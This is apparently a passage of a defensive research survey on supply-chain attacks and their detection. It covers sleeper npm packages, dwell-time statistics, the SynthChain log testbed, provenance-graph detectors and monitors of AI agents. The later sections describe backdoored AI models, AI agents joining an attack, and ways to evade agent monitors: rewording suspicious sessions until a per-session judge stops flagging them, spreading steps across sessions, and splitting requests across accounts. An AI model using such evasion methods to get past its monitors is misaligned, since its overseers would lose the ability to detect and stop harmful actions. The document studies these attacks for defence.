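- A campaign from February 2026 steals some credentials immediately but waits between 48 and 96 hours before it collects more and spreads. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the security company Socket found 19 malicious packages and four "sleeper" packages that contained nothing harmful.
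- In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 packages that first collected information about developers' computers. The operator could switch on the full attack later from a server.

Amazon has also seen attackers divide malicious code among several packages. Each package looks harmless alone, and the attack runs only in a program that installs all of them. In other cases the published package is clean but loads instructions from a website the attacker controls, so every installed copy can become malicious at once without a new release. A registry that scans each release once would miss that change. Amazon gives no numbers for any of these methods, so they may still be rare.

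### How long intruders stay undetected

Registries can observe how long a package was available, but not how long an attacker stayed inside a company that installed it. Mandiant measures this as dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get jobs at technology companies under false identities.

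Companies that discovered an intrusion themselves did so after about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days. Attackers who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which may then encrypt the victim's files for ransom. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

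A median of 122 days is far longer than the 24 hours to 30 days covered by most of the correlation rules discussed earlier. It is also longer than the 90 days for which many companies keep logs, so an investigator who arrives on day 122 has no logs from the first 32 days, including the original entry. Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor remained undetected for nearly 400 days, often on network devices that keep few records.

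Mandiant's data have a selection problem too. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), they cover more than 500,000 hours of work and come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. They leave out any intrusion that nobody had noticed by the end of the year, however long it had lasted. Organisations that hire Mandiant are also not a random sample. And the figures cover intrusions of all kinds, so they show how long intruders can stay hidden but not how long supply-chain attackers usually do.

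Only 0.2% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 analysis started in the supply chain. In the newer figures, flaws in exposed software account for 32% of intrusions, voice phishing for 11% and email phishing for 6%. A company with a limited budget has good reason to deal with those first.

The 0.2% figure may be too low because it depends on how far back investigators can trace an intrusion. If attackers steal a password through a malicious package in March and use it in August, the victim may see only a login with a stolen password. Exposure is also far more common than confirmed intrusion. Amazon cites a Wiz finding that the attack on debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Most of the affected companies probably never needed an investigation, so they would not appear in Mandiant's statistics.

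### Scanning model registries

Operators of model registries can also scan uploads, but false alarms are a serious problem. A scanner for pickle files looks for instructions that call functions when someone loads the model. Harmless models contain such calls too, because the format uses them to rebuild saved data, so the scanner has to distinguish dangerous calls from safe ones.

Base rates are again the problem. Suppose 200 of the two million models on Hugging Face contained malicious code, and a scanner found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 20,000 false alarms, and just under 1% of the flagged models would be malicious. They could reduce the work by grouping the alerts, for example by the account that uploaded the model or the address its code contacts. The scan would still miss a backdoor in the weights, because it examines the code in a file,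 not what the model has learned.

### Whether AI makes long campaigns cheaper

Amazon thinks generative AI already helps attackers build a false reputation. Many malicious packages used to be recognizable by their broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks. Attackers can now generate clean code, convincing documentation and a plausible history of contributions, and vary each package enough that it doesn't match known ones. This weakens some checks that examine one package at a time. Amazon is reporting its researchers' observations, however, and does not measure how many hours of work attackers save.

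In the XZ Utils attack, Jia Tan spent more than two years sending patches, reviewing other people's code and answering users' questions. AI models can do much of this work. The wait is harder to shorten, since a maintainer still has to decide that a newcomer deserves publishing rights, but AI could let an attacker wait in several projects at once. Suppose one false identity has a 5% chance of gaining such rights, and AI does nine tenths of the work. The attacker could then run ten identities with the effort one used to take, and the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to about 40%.

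Mandiant found less change in the attacks it investigated. Kutscher writes that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still resulted from human mistakes and failures of basic security. Mandiant investigated one supply-chain compromise in which the malware looked for AI tools on infected computers and used them to search for credentials. The tools saved the attackers some work after the break-in but did not help them earn trust beforehand.

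Mandiant's figures end in December 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a three-day attack. The incident is good evidence that agents can do much of the technical work of an intrusion, but weaker evidence about long campaigns, because the agents did not have to persuade a maintainer to trust them or keep up a false identity for months.

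## A testbed measurement of what each log records

Researchers who stage an attack know every step, so they can count the ones that left no trace, which investigators of a real attack cannot do. In *SynthChain*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) re-enacted seven supply-chain attacks on monitored machines and measured how much of each they could recover from the victim's logs. Even with every log available, their program recognised only 13 of 27 expected steps and could not trace a path between any two of them. Much of this failure came from the program's rules, which did not use all the evidence in the logs.

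Earlier datasets mostly treat each package separately. *QUT-DV25*, for example, contains recordings of single PyPI packages running in a sandbox. These recordings helped expose four malicious packages that had passed as harmless and had thousands of downloads each. But researchers cannot use them to study how well a victim's logs reveal a whole attack.

### Seven attacks and their traces

Five of the re-enactments use real malware. The other two, of attacks on a build pipeline and an AI model, follow published descriptions. The table also shows how many records contain an indicator of compromise.

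| Attack | Route to the victim | Log records | Records with an indicator | Steps recognised, best single log | Steps recognised, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden image | PyPI package with a misspelt name | 23,534 | 656 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Start-up folder | PyPI package with a misspelt name | 53,978 | 78 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Parallel scripts | npm package | 88,674 | 289 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
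| Dependency chain | Two npm packages | 188,270 | 51 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 3CX | Tampered trading program | 7,453 | 833 | No figure | 1 of 4 |
| Build pipeline | Leaked pipeline credentials | 9,774 | 377 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Backdoored model | Tampered model in a container | 222,046 | 635 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | | 593,729 | 2,919 | 9 of 23 | 13 of 27 |

Tan and colleagues also simulated ordinary work on the machines, such as browsing, software updates and remote logins, so that the logs would include harmless actions resembling the malicious ones. They then checked the logs line by line and marked every record that contained an indicator. There were 40 log files of 11 types, and 18 of the files contained no indicators.

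More indicators did not mean that the program recognised more steps. The 3CX re-enactment left 833 indicators among 7,453 records, yet the program recognised one step in four. It recognised three in the dependency chain, which left only 51 indicators among 188,270 records.

Which log contained the indicators depended partly on the protocol the attackers chose. Zeek, a program that records network traffic, keeps a separate log for each protocol. Its log of encrypted connections contained indicators only in the dependency-chain attack, where the attackers used HTTPS. Its log of unencrypted web traffic contained them in two other attacks, which used plain HTTP. A defender who keeps only one of these logs may miss attacks that use the other protocol.

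### How the program reconstructs an attack

The program first sorts records under the five labels from the opening section: installation, authentication, download, outbound connection and exfiltration. It applies the same simple rules, mostly keywords, to every log. Each attack has three or four expected steps, and a step counts as recognised if at least one record receives its label.

The program then builds an event graph in which each record is a node. It links two records that are close in time if they come from the same machine, share a process or user, share a connection number, or involve the same pair of network addresses. A link means only that one event may have depended on the other. For each expected step, the program takes the earliest record with the right label and tries to connect it to the record for the next step. It gives the result one of three grades:

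- **Connected:** a path of at most eight links joins the two records.
- **Weakly connected:** there is no such path, but the later record follows within an hour.
- **Gap:** there is no path, and more than an hour separates the records.

Across all seven attacks, the program graded four links as weak and four as gaps, and none as connected. The weak links spanned 2 to 40 minutes, and the gaps spanned 1.8 to 144.8 hours.

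A weak link is very little evidence. If a developer's computer makes an average of two harmless downloads an hour, at random times, there is an 86% chance that at least one will occur within an hour after an installation. The earliest record with a given label may also be harmless, since the simulated users installed software too. Tan and colleagues note that such attacks usually finish within a single session, so a gap of six days suggests that the program may have picked an unrelated event. Recognising a step therefore doesn't guarantee that the program found the attacker's action.

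The published reconstruction score does not resolve this doubt. It multiplies the share of steps recognised by the share of neighbouring steps that are at most ten minutes apart. But the average scores (0.403 for the best single logs, 0.639 for the best pairs and 0.488 for all logs) equal what the first factor alone would give. The second factor must therefore have been 1 in every attack, even though four pairs of neighbouring steps were hours apart. This is probably because the score measures the time between the last record of one label and the first record of the next, and labels that recur throughout the day overlap.

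### One log, two logs or all of them

Tan and colleagues report that the best single log reveals 39.1% of the expected steps, the best pair 63.6%, and all logs together 48.1%. They describe the improvement from one log to two as about 1.6-fold, but the single-log figure covers six attacks and the pair figure only three, because the other attacks had no suitable pairs.

Three attacks have figures for both the best single log and the best pair of logs. In these attacks, the best single log reveals 5 of 11 steps, and the best pair reveals 7, the same number as all the logs together. Across the six attacks with a single-log figure, using all the logs raises the total from 9 of 23 steps to 12, adding one step in each of three attacks and none in the other three.

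These figures also favour the single log, because the researchers picked the best one for each attack after seeing the results, whereas a defender has to choose before the attack. The best was the process log for the hidden image, the general system log for three other attacks, and the log of Suricata, a network intrusion detector, for the remaining two. The average single log revealed 26.3% of the steps.

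The choice of a second log also matters. In the two npm attacks, Zeek alone revealed two of the eight expected steps. Adding the general system log raised this to five because it contained the package manager's commands, which Zeek could not record. Adding the audit log instead, which records low-level actions on the machine, revealed no further steps.

Extra logs can also introduce errors. In the backdoored-model attack, Suricata alone revealed two of the three steps. With all the logs, the program still recognised only those two, but it also reported two other steps, an authentication and an installation, that were not expected in the attack, so half of its reported steps were wrong. This contradicts the main results, which give a perfect precision of 1.0 for every combination of logs. The detailed results also mention an unexpected step in both the 3CX and build-pipeline attacks.

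### Three steps out of four in an npm attack

In the dependency-chain attack, a developer installs two malicious npm packages one after the other. The first gets a token from a remote server, and the second fetches and runs more code.

The system log recorded the installation and the commands that downloaded files. Adding Zeek's log revealed the outbound connection, with its time and addresses. Three more logs brought the total to 188,270 records but revealed no further steps in the attack.

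Tan and colleagues attribute this comparatively good result to join keys, meaning the machines, users, processes or network addresses that the records share. An analyst could probably use these to connect the commands with the network traffic, but the program graded no link in any attack as connected. This case is therefore better evidence that two kinds of log complement each other than that the program can join them.

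The program did not find the fourth step, exfiltration. The two packages contain no code that collects data and sends it out, so only the script they download could have done this. Whether exfiltration belongs in the list of expected steps is debatable. Without it, the program would have recognised all three remaining steps.

### One step out of four in the hidden-image attack

The hidden-image attack begins with colorsapi, a Python package named to resemble the genuine colorapi. Its installation script downloads an 8.6-megabyte picture. The attackers hid code in the lowest bit of the picture's colour values, where a change is too small to see. The script extracts the code and runs it inside the Python process.

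The code then connects to the attackers' server over SSH, the remote-login protocol. It loads 265 megabytes of tools into memory over 70 minutes, an average of 63 kilobytes a second, slow enough to avoid many bandwidth alarms. The attackers search the machine, pack what they find into a zip file and send it through the same connection. The whole attack takes 116 minutes, while most automated sandboxes stop after 10 to 15 minutes.

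The program recognised only the installation, which it could do from the 345 records in the process log. Four other logs added more than 8,000 records but did not help it recognise any other step. Another 15,000 records were performance counters, almost two thirds of the data collected.

An analyst could have learned much more from the same logs. All 73 Python processes ran from a folder named after the malicious package, so an analyst could use the folder name to link the processes to the package. The connection log records which program made each connection. Python itself, instead of a normal SSH program, made 46 SSH connections to one server. Python also received 274 megabytes and sent only 2.3.

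Developers use both Python and SSH every day, so a monitor that raised an alert for either would produce many false alarms. The folder name lets the analyst connect an SSH session to a newly installed package, which more performance counters would not have helped her do.

### Missing evidence or missed evidence

Tan and colleagues searched the victim's raw logs by hand for each of the 14 steps that the program had missed. They found at least partial evidence for all 14 and a usable join key for 13. This contradicts their initial explanation of the hidden-image result, which they had attributed partly to a lack of join keys. They attributed ten of the misses to overly cautious rules and the other four to ambiguous evidence.

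If the rules had caught those ten steps, the program would have recognised 23 of 27, or 85%. Gaps in the rules therefore explain most of the missed steps behind the reported 48.1%. But 85% is too optimistic for a real defender, because the researchers knew the attackers' addresses and could search for them. Looser rules would also label more harmless events as attacks.

Better rules could also make a single log look more useful. In the parallel-scripts attack, the program recognised only the outbound connection in Suricata's log, but the audit found signs of the download and the exfiltration there too, so that log held evidence of three of the four steps. Detecting the installation still required a log from the machine itself, so combining logs would have helped, but by less than the published figures suggest.

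Tan and colleagues distinguish three reasons a reconstruction fails. Each requires a different remedy, so collecting more logs alone may not solve the problem.

Some actions leave no direct trace. The researchers listed 47 attack actions and found at least one indicator for 37. These included all 31 actions involved in breaking in, running code, staying on the machine, controlling it and sending data out, but only 6 of the 16 involved in exploring the machine, collecting data or taking credentials. Of the ten actions without an indicator, nine happened in memory and encryption hid the other. A victim can therefore learn that data was sent out without learning which files or passwords it contained, and may have to replace every credential on the machine. Better correlation cannot recover an action that no log recorded, so the defender needs a new data source or has to rely on indirect signs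 such as a sudden rise in traffic.

In cases of **broken attribution**, two records lack a shared identifier to link them. For example, a network log may record a suspicious connection but not the process that opened it. Logging that process with the connection would fix this, as would giving each container and cloud request a number that appears in every relevant log. The audit found few such cases, which suggests that the program failed to connect any steps more because of its matching method than because of the logs.

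**Ambiguity.** A record may be complete and still fit a harmless explanation. All four ambiguous steps in the audit were exfiltration, because sending stolen data looks much like an ordinary upload. In the 3CX attack, the Windows log recorded connections to outside servers but not how many bytes they carried. Byte counts would have made the evidence much easier to interpret.

### Waiting for a later step

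Signs of an installation or download can be less ambiguous when combined with signs of a later step. Tan and colleagues first flagged every period with signs of an installation or download, which gave 74 harmless periods and 71 hostile ones. When they also required signs of a later step, 21 harmless and 36 hostile periods remained. The remaining hostile periods included at least one from each of the seven attacks.

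The requirement removed 72% of the harmless periods but also about half of the hostile ones, so it improved the odds that a flagged period was hostile by a factor of about 1.8. This helps an analyst decide what to examine first, but it does not overcome the base-rate problem. A 72% reduction would turn a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 3,500, while Axelsson's example required 1 in 100,000.

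The filter kept all seven attacks, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a filter that misses a third of all attacks would still keep all seven about 6% of the time. Waiting for the later step is also risky, because that step may be the theft itself. The researchers present the result as a measure of how many candidates remain, not as a test of a finished detector. Tan and colleagues use the same data for *FuseChain*, one of the detectors in the next section.

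### Which records to keep, and for how long

The testbed results support combining a machine log with a network log. The government guidance *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, which advises organisations on what to send to their central monitoring system, has similar priorities, covering endpoint logs first and network devices second. For attacks on build pipelines, Tan and colleagues also recommend the cloud provider's records of logins and requests, because important actions may take place in the cloud account.

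Companies often save money by keeping only a random sample of their records. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each log. Combinations of logs lost less performance than single logs, because one log could sometimes supply a step missing from another. At 10%, single logs and combinations all performed badly.

Sampling loses evidence of links more easily than evidence of steps. If a company keeps a random quarter of its records, a step that leaves ten records has a 94% chance that at least one survives. But a path of eight links requires nine particular records, and the chance that all nine survive is about four in a million. Even if the company keeps three quarters of its records, that chance is only 7.5%. The testbed could not measure this loss because the program had found no such paths in the full data.

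Removing duplicates is safer. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that drops repeated entries within a time window before signing the log, and cites earlier work finding that redundant entries take up space without helping detection or investigation. But a monitor that adds up weak evidence would still need to know how often an event occurred, so the system should at least count the repeats.

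Summarizing log records can remove a join key or make a useful comparison impossible, even when the company keeps every record. *ESAFE* (2021) gives the example of a network log that stores only a checksum of the settings a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection. An analyst can check whether two programs offered identical settings, but not whether the settings were similar, because a small difference produces a completely different checksum. Storing the full settings for every connection would take too much space. CISA's August 2026 logging guidance warns of the same problem. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, a source can be fully connected and still useless if its records arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps.

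*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires US federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must have synchronised timestamps and allow investigators to determine the attack vector. However, the maturity level that agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guidance requires only three months of searchable logs.

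Keeping logs for a year is enough for many intrusions but not for the slowest. A SolarWinds customer that installed the infected update in April 2020 could still have retrieved the record in December, though it would no longer have been searchable. SolarWinds itself would have lost the first traces of its attackers. A year is also too short for intrusions like those that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor. The previous federal rule required 30 months, according to Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. OMB abandoned it because storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies.

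A company could keep a small set of join keys for much longer than its full logs. If it runs 1,000 builds a day, each with 40 packages, and stores 100 bytes per package, it would collect 4 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes over thirty months. An investigator could use these records to find which builds had installed a package that turned out to be malicious, but not to learn what the attacker did.

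### Slow attacks and the limits of the testbed

The re-enactments cover what happens on the victim's machines after a malicious component arrives. They leave out the takeover of a registry or a maintainer's account, and the months in which an attacker earns a maintainer's trust. The measurement would therefore miss most of the preparation for the XZ attack.

Tan and colleagues argue that how long an attack lasts does not affect whether a phase leaves joinable evidence. This is true when a machine writes the record, but not after the record expires. Their program's grades also depend on time. After a wait as long as SUNBURST's, it would grade the link as a gap unless it found a path of shared identifiers across those days.

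The simulated attackers vary their timing and the order of their commands, but they do not adapt their methods to evade the monitor. For example, they do not try to avoid its keywords or wait out its one-hour limit. The monitor's rules may therefore perform worse against a careful attacker than they did in the testbed.

The backdoored model is also easier to observe than many other backdoored models would be. When it recognises its trigger, it connects to the attackers' server, and Suricata and Zeek can record that connection. A backdoor that only changed the model's answers, like the one in the insurer example, would not need such a connection, so the machine's logs could show only normal use.

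## Trials of detectors that combine weak evidence

The testbed program recognised only actions that matched its keywords. Other detectors learn what normal activity looks like and score how far new events depart from it, so they work without a list of suspicious commands. Researchers have tried such detectors on machine logs and, more recently, on conversations with AI agents. Several found more attacks than monitors that judge one event at a time, but they also raised many false alarms. Some of the best published figures do not measure what a defender needs to know.

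### From log records to a suspicious subgraph

A provenance-based detector turns each log record into an edge, a link between two nodes of a graph. Each edge has a type, such as "read" or "connect", and a time. Suppose the insurer's build pipeline records that an installer started a Python process, which read a settings file and then connected to an outside address. The detector links the installer to the process, the process to the file, and the process to the address. These three edges share the Python process, so they form a chain even if thousands of unrelated records separate them in the log.

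The detector must then identify which parts of the graph are suspicious. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known approaches. HOLMES correlates suspicious flows of information through the graph. KAIROS, a later system, uses a neural network to model how the graph changes over time and gives each event an anomaly score. *Kairos* (2023) presents it as the first system to both detect anomalies across a whole machine and summarise them in short attack graphs without prior knowledge of attacks. Working without prior knowledge matters for supply-chain attacks because the first victims have no indicators of compromise to search for.

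Two newer detectors, Velox and Orthrus, train on a harmless period and learn to predict the type of each edge from the nodes at its ends. Edges they predict badly get high scores, and each node takes the highest score among its edges. They raise an alarm when a node scores higher than every node in a separate harmless period, called the validation period. An analyst can then follow the edges outwards from the flagged node, through the neighbourhood called the suspicious subgraph, to see what started the process and what it touched.

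It can be very large because a process that runs for months, such as a web server, becomes linked to almost everything on the machine. Researchers call this dependence explosion.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that when the alarm threshold is the highest of N validation scores, a harmless node exceeds it with probability 1/(N + 1), provided harmless behaviour does not change. The amount of validation data therefore sets the false-positive rate, whether or not the operator intended that rate. A company that validates on 10,000 nodes and then monitors 1,000,000 should expect about 100 false alarms. In one test, Moon and colleagues used only part of the validation data, and the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, even though the model and its test scores were unchanged.

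### How accurate are graph detectors?

Papers on provenance-based detectors often report nearly perfect results. Moon and colleagues audited nine released detectors and found that some of these results depend on unusual scoring.

ThreaTrace, for example, raised 994 alarms on a dataset called CADETS, but only seven of the flagged nodes were on its own list of attack-related nodes. A random choice of 994 nodes would have included about 36 from the list. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are genuine, but ThreaTrace's scoring method gives a precision of 93.8%. The method counts every listed node within two links of an alarm as detected, and it ignores false alarms within two links of a listed node. The published totals imply that it counted 12,847 nodes as detected on the basis of 151 alarms, and counted the other 843 alarms as false.

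A false alarm close to an attack could still help an analyst, but when Moon and colleagues examined Velox's false alarms, they found that comparable harmless nodes were often close to the attack too.

Four of the detectors used the attack labels in the test data to choose a model version or a threshold, but a defender has no such labels before an attack. For Velox and Orthrus, using the final version of each model instead lowered a measure of attack coverage by 0.16 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

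The table shows how many nodes an analyst would have to check, starting with the most suspicious, before every staged attack had appeared at least once. Moon and colleagues ran 5 to 40 trained copies of each detector in a shared framework, and the figures are averages over those copies.

| Detector | CADETS | CLEARSCOPE | THEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 8,804 | 46 | 1,600 |
| Orthrus | 1,228 | 15 | 15,377 |
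| Velox | 1,174 | 47 | 443 |

A security team could check the nodes for CLEARSCOPE in a morning, but few teams could check as many as the other two datasets require. A detector that does well on one dataset may also do very badly on another.

Guerra and colleagues tested whether learning is necessary by comparing four learned detectors with a simple allowlist, which flags any process whose name or path did not occur in the training data. They used four datasets from exercises organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. At the thresholds the detectors would have used in practice, the allowlist had the best balance of precision and recall (the share of attack processes found) on all four.

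That balance was still poor. On CADETS, Velox's alarms had an average precision of 88%, but it found well under 1% of the attack processes, and the allowlist found about 1%. An analyst using either one might have noticed that something was wrong but would have seen little of the attack. On THEIA, the allowlist found about 60% of the attack processes and wrongly flagged 0.24% of the harmless ones. Theseus, a detector that Guerra and colleagues built for the comparison, found about as many of the attack processes on THEIA as the allowlist did, but wrongly flagged only about 0.01% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it did much better than the allowlist.

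THEIA also had the most complete logs, with 87% of the descriptive fields, such as paths and commands, filled in, compared with 24% for CADETS. Guerra and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in other ways, so better logs may not fully explain Theseus's success. Still, the result suggests that a company with sparse logs will gain little from a more sophisticated model.

An allowlist can also miss supply-chain attacks that hide inside approved programs. It might have flagged SUNSPOT, a new program on SolarWinds' build server, but it would probably have missed SUNBURST on customers' machines, because that backdoor ran inside Orion, which had a familiar name and was in its usual place.

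### How FuseChain ranks events

The DARPA exercises staged intrusions into ordinary computers, so they say little about malicious packages. FuseChain, which Tan and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies the graph method to the seven supply-chain attacks in the SynthChain testbed. It works in six steps:

1. FuseChain puts the records from all logs on a common timeline. Each becomes an event with a time, a source, an action, a target and the name of the log it came from. Where a record has no time, FuseChain uses its position in the log.
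2. It builds a typed graph from these events. There are 11 types of node, including packages, processes, files, credentials and alerts, and 14 types of observed action, such as "execute", "connect" and "use credential".
3. A neural network learns to predict the next link. It keeps a running memory of each node's past activity, and trains by distinguishing real events from false ones in which the software has replaced the target with a random node.
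4. Each new event gets an anomaly score of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the link. An expected link with p = 0.9 scores 0.1, and a surprising one with p = 0.01 scores 4.6.
5. FuseChain retrieves the 500 events with the highest scores for an analyst.
6. A separate small model, the decoder, labels each retrieved event with one of the seven attack stages described in the opening section.

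For each attack, Tan and colleagues trained the network on the first 70% of events and tested it on the rest. They measured its ranking of events by AUROC, the probability that a random attack-related event scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). FuseChain averaged 0.638 across all seven attacks, although another comparison in the paper gives 0.616. Two graph models that ignore the timing of events reached about 0.54, so remembering past activity helped.

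But 0.638 is still a weak signal. If the scores followed the normal distributions in the earlier example of 40 faint events, hostile events would score on average only half a standard deviation above harmless ones. A monitor that had correctly linked all 40 would detect the attack about 6% of the time, instead of 94%.

A ranking based only on alerts from an intrusion detector reached a much higher AUROC of 0.948, but it applied to only three of the seven attacks. On those three, its top 500 events covered an average of 22% of the observable attack stages, while FuseChain covered 40.5% across all seven. Alerts on known patterns are very good evidence when they occur, but they reveal less of the attack, so a defender has good reason to use both methods.

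Tan and colleagues did not run KAIROS, Orthrus or similar systems on the same data, because those systems would have needed major changes. The results therefore can't show whether FuseChain is better than existing provenance-based detectors.

On average, 19.1% of the top 500 events were attack-related, meaning that they contained an indicator of compromise. This was only a modest improvement on the average of 12.8% for the test data as a whole.

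| Scenario | Attack-related share of all test events | Attack-related share of the top 500 | Stages the decoder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 23.8% | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 23.0% | 69.4% | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 21.2% | 10.8% | 6 of 6 |
| 7 | 9.7% | 24.2% | 2 of 6 |

In scenarios 1 and 6, an analyst would have found more attack-related events by picking 500 at random. In scenarios 2 and 4, where such events were rare, FuseChain raised their share about fivefold, but the analyst would still have had to look through more than 490 other events to find a handful. Hostile events are also rare in real logs, so real logs usually resemble scenarios 2 and 4 more than the others.

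### A stage named from the wrong event

The paper's most prominent result is a stage recall of 0.881. Stage recall is the share of an attack's observable stages that appear among the labels of the top 500 events. A stage is observable if it left an indicator in the logs, so stages that left none do not lower the score.

Stage recall does not check whether the decoder inferred a stage from an event that belonged to it, and it does not penalize naming stages that did not occur. A decoder that assigned one of the seven labels at random to each of 500 events would almost certainly use all seven and score a perfect 1.0. High stage recall is therefore no evidence that an analyst could follow the attack.

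Tan and colleagues also scored the same version of the model more strictly, counting a stage only if a retrieved event contained an indicator for it. Recall was then 0.476, which supports this concern, because the decoder must often have named the right stage from the wrong event. In scenario 2, for example, the decoder named all six observable stages, although the test period contained only about 25 attack-related events.

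An analyst who relied on these labels might conclude that the attackers had sent data out, and then examine a harmless backup as evidence. The decoder also needs labelled examples of attack stages for training, and many companies don't have them.

The weakest result, 0.333, came from scenario 7. Tan and colleagues number the scenarios without naming them, but if the order follows SynthChain's, this is the backdoored AI model. In the default version, almost a quarter of its top 500 events were attack-related, but they were mostly the same kind of evidence and covered just one of the six observable stages.

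FuseChain can reduce such repetition by limiting how many similar events enter the top 500. With the default version of the model, the limit raised the share of stages backed by indicators from 0.524 to 0.655. The scores did not change, so the improvement came entirely from showing the analyst a more varied selection.

### Monitors that remember earlier sessions

The requests people send to AI agents are another source of weak evidence. Most monitors judge each conversation, or session, separately. An attacker can exploit this by asking an agent to read a configuration file in one session, summarise it in another and send the summary to an outside address in a third.

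*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a test for monitors of such attacks. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary series of harmless sessions, and 14 harmless series that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals.

The sets differ only in the wording of the attacks. In the original set, a monitor that reads one session at a time can recognise every attack. For the rewritten set, a language model rephrased the suspicious sessions until that monitor no longer flagged them, or until six attempts had failed. The model had to keep concrete details such as addresses and file names, so a monitor could still use these to connect the sessions.

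Azarafrooz compared three monitors, all based on the same Claude model. The per-session judge reads each session alone. The full-log reader gets every message from all sessions at once. The third monitor reads a memory that holds up to 50 items.

To fill this memory, a program converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the embedding with those of example messages that comply with the agent's policy, and stores the message only if it differs enough from them. If the memory overflows, the program merges two items with similar meanings, favouring pairs with high suspicion scores.

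| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary series | False alarms, attack-like series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Rewriting the attacks cut the recall of the per-session judge and the full-log reader by nearly half, and that of the memory by about a quarter. The memory also raised the fewest false alarms. The full-log reader missed six rewritten attacks that the per-session judge caught. Lack of space did not cause its failures, since even the longest log took up only 15% of what the model could read at once. Azarafrooz's explanation is that the many harmless-looking sessions made the few suspicious ones seem unimportant, much as adding harmless events to a sum hides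 a faint attack.

One of the 26 attacks is a supply-chain backdoor. The per-session judge missed the rewritten version, but both monitors with access to several sessions caught it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single synthetic example.

The attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so a 50-item memory never filled up during an attack. The trial tested whether filtering out ordinary messages helps, not whether a small memory can retain the right evidence over months. The monitor with the memory also received different instructions from the full-log reader, and Azarafrooz acknowledges that these may explain part of the difference in their results.

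The sample is small too. On the rewritten set, the memory-based monitor caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the reader caught. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. The trial also does not show that the monitors would have acted in time, because each gave one verdict on a whole scenario.

Azarafrooz is the only author and works for a company, Intrinsec AI. The judge, the readers and the rewriting model all belong to the Claude family, so wording that misleads one may be especially likely to mislead the others. Azarafrooz says that the results are directional and that he did not optimise the instructions. Another group would need to repeat the trial with other models before anyone could rely on the ranking.

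### Do requests reveal more than logs?

Azarafrooz also gives a theoretical reason to monitor requests instead of the logs that security teams normally use. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the requests to the agent, E what the agent then does, and L the resulting logs. If each depends only on the one before it, they form a chain G → P → E → L, and a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

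I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(G; P) is the mutual information between the goal G and the requests P, which measures how much knowing the requests reduces uncertainty about the goal. Each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any, so the logs contain at most as much as the requests do.

The theorem is correct, but the chain often does not fit a supply-chain attack. An attacker who publishes a malicious package influences what a machine does without sending any request to an agent. The insurer's build pipeline, for instance, installed the package automatically. The logs then contain evidence of the attacker's goal that the requests lack, and the inequality no longer applies.

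Even where the chain is accurate, the inequality limits only what an ideal monitor could learn. In CSTM-Bench, the full-log reader had all the information that went into the 50-item memory, and more, yet it caught fewer attacks, so having more information didn't guarantee better detection. The benchmark contains no system logs, so it doesn't test whether requests are better evidence than logs, and a defender who can collect both can use both.

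### Grouping requests across accounts

An attacker can also spread requests over many user accounts. In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a stateful monitor against this tactic in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their test attack divided hacking exercises among several accounts so that no single account's requests revealed the overall aim. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks of this kind.

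The accounts share no join key, so the stateful monitor groups requests by similarity. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests. If none is close enough, it opens a new cluster.
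3. It stores the request and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
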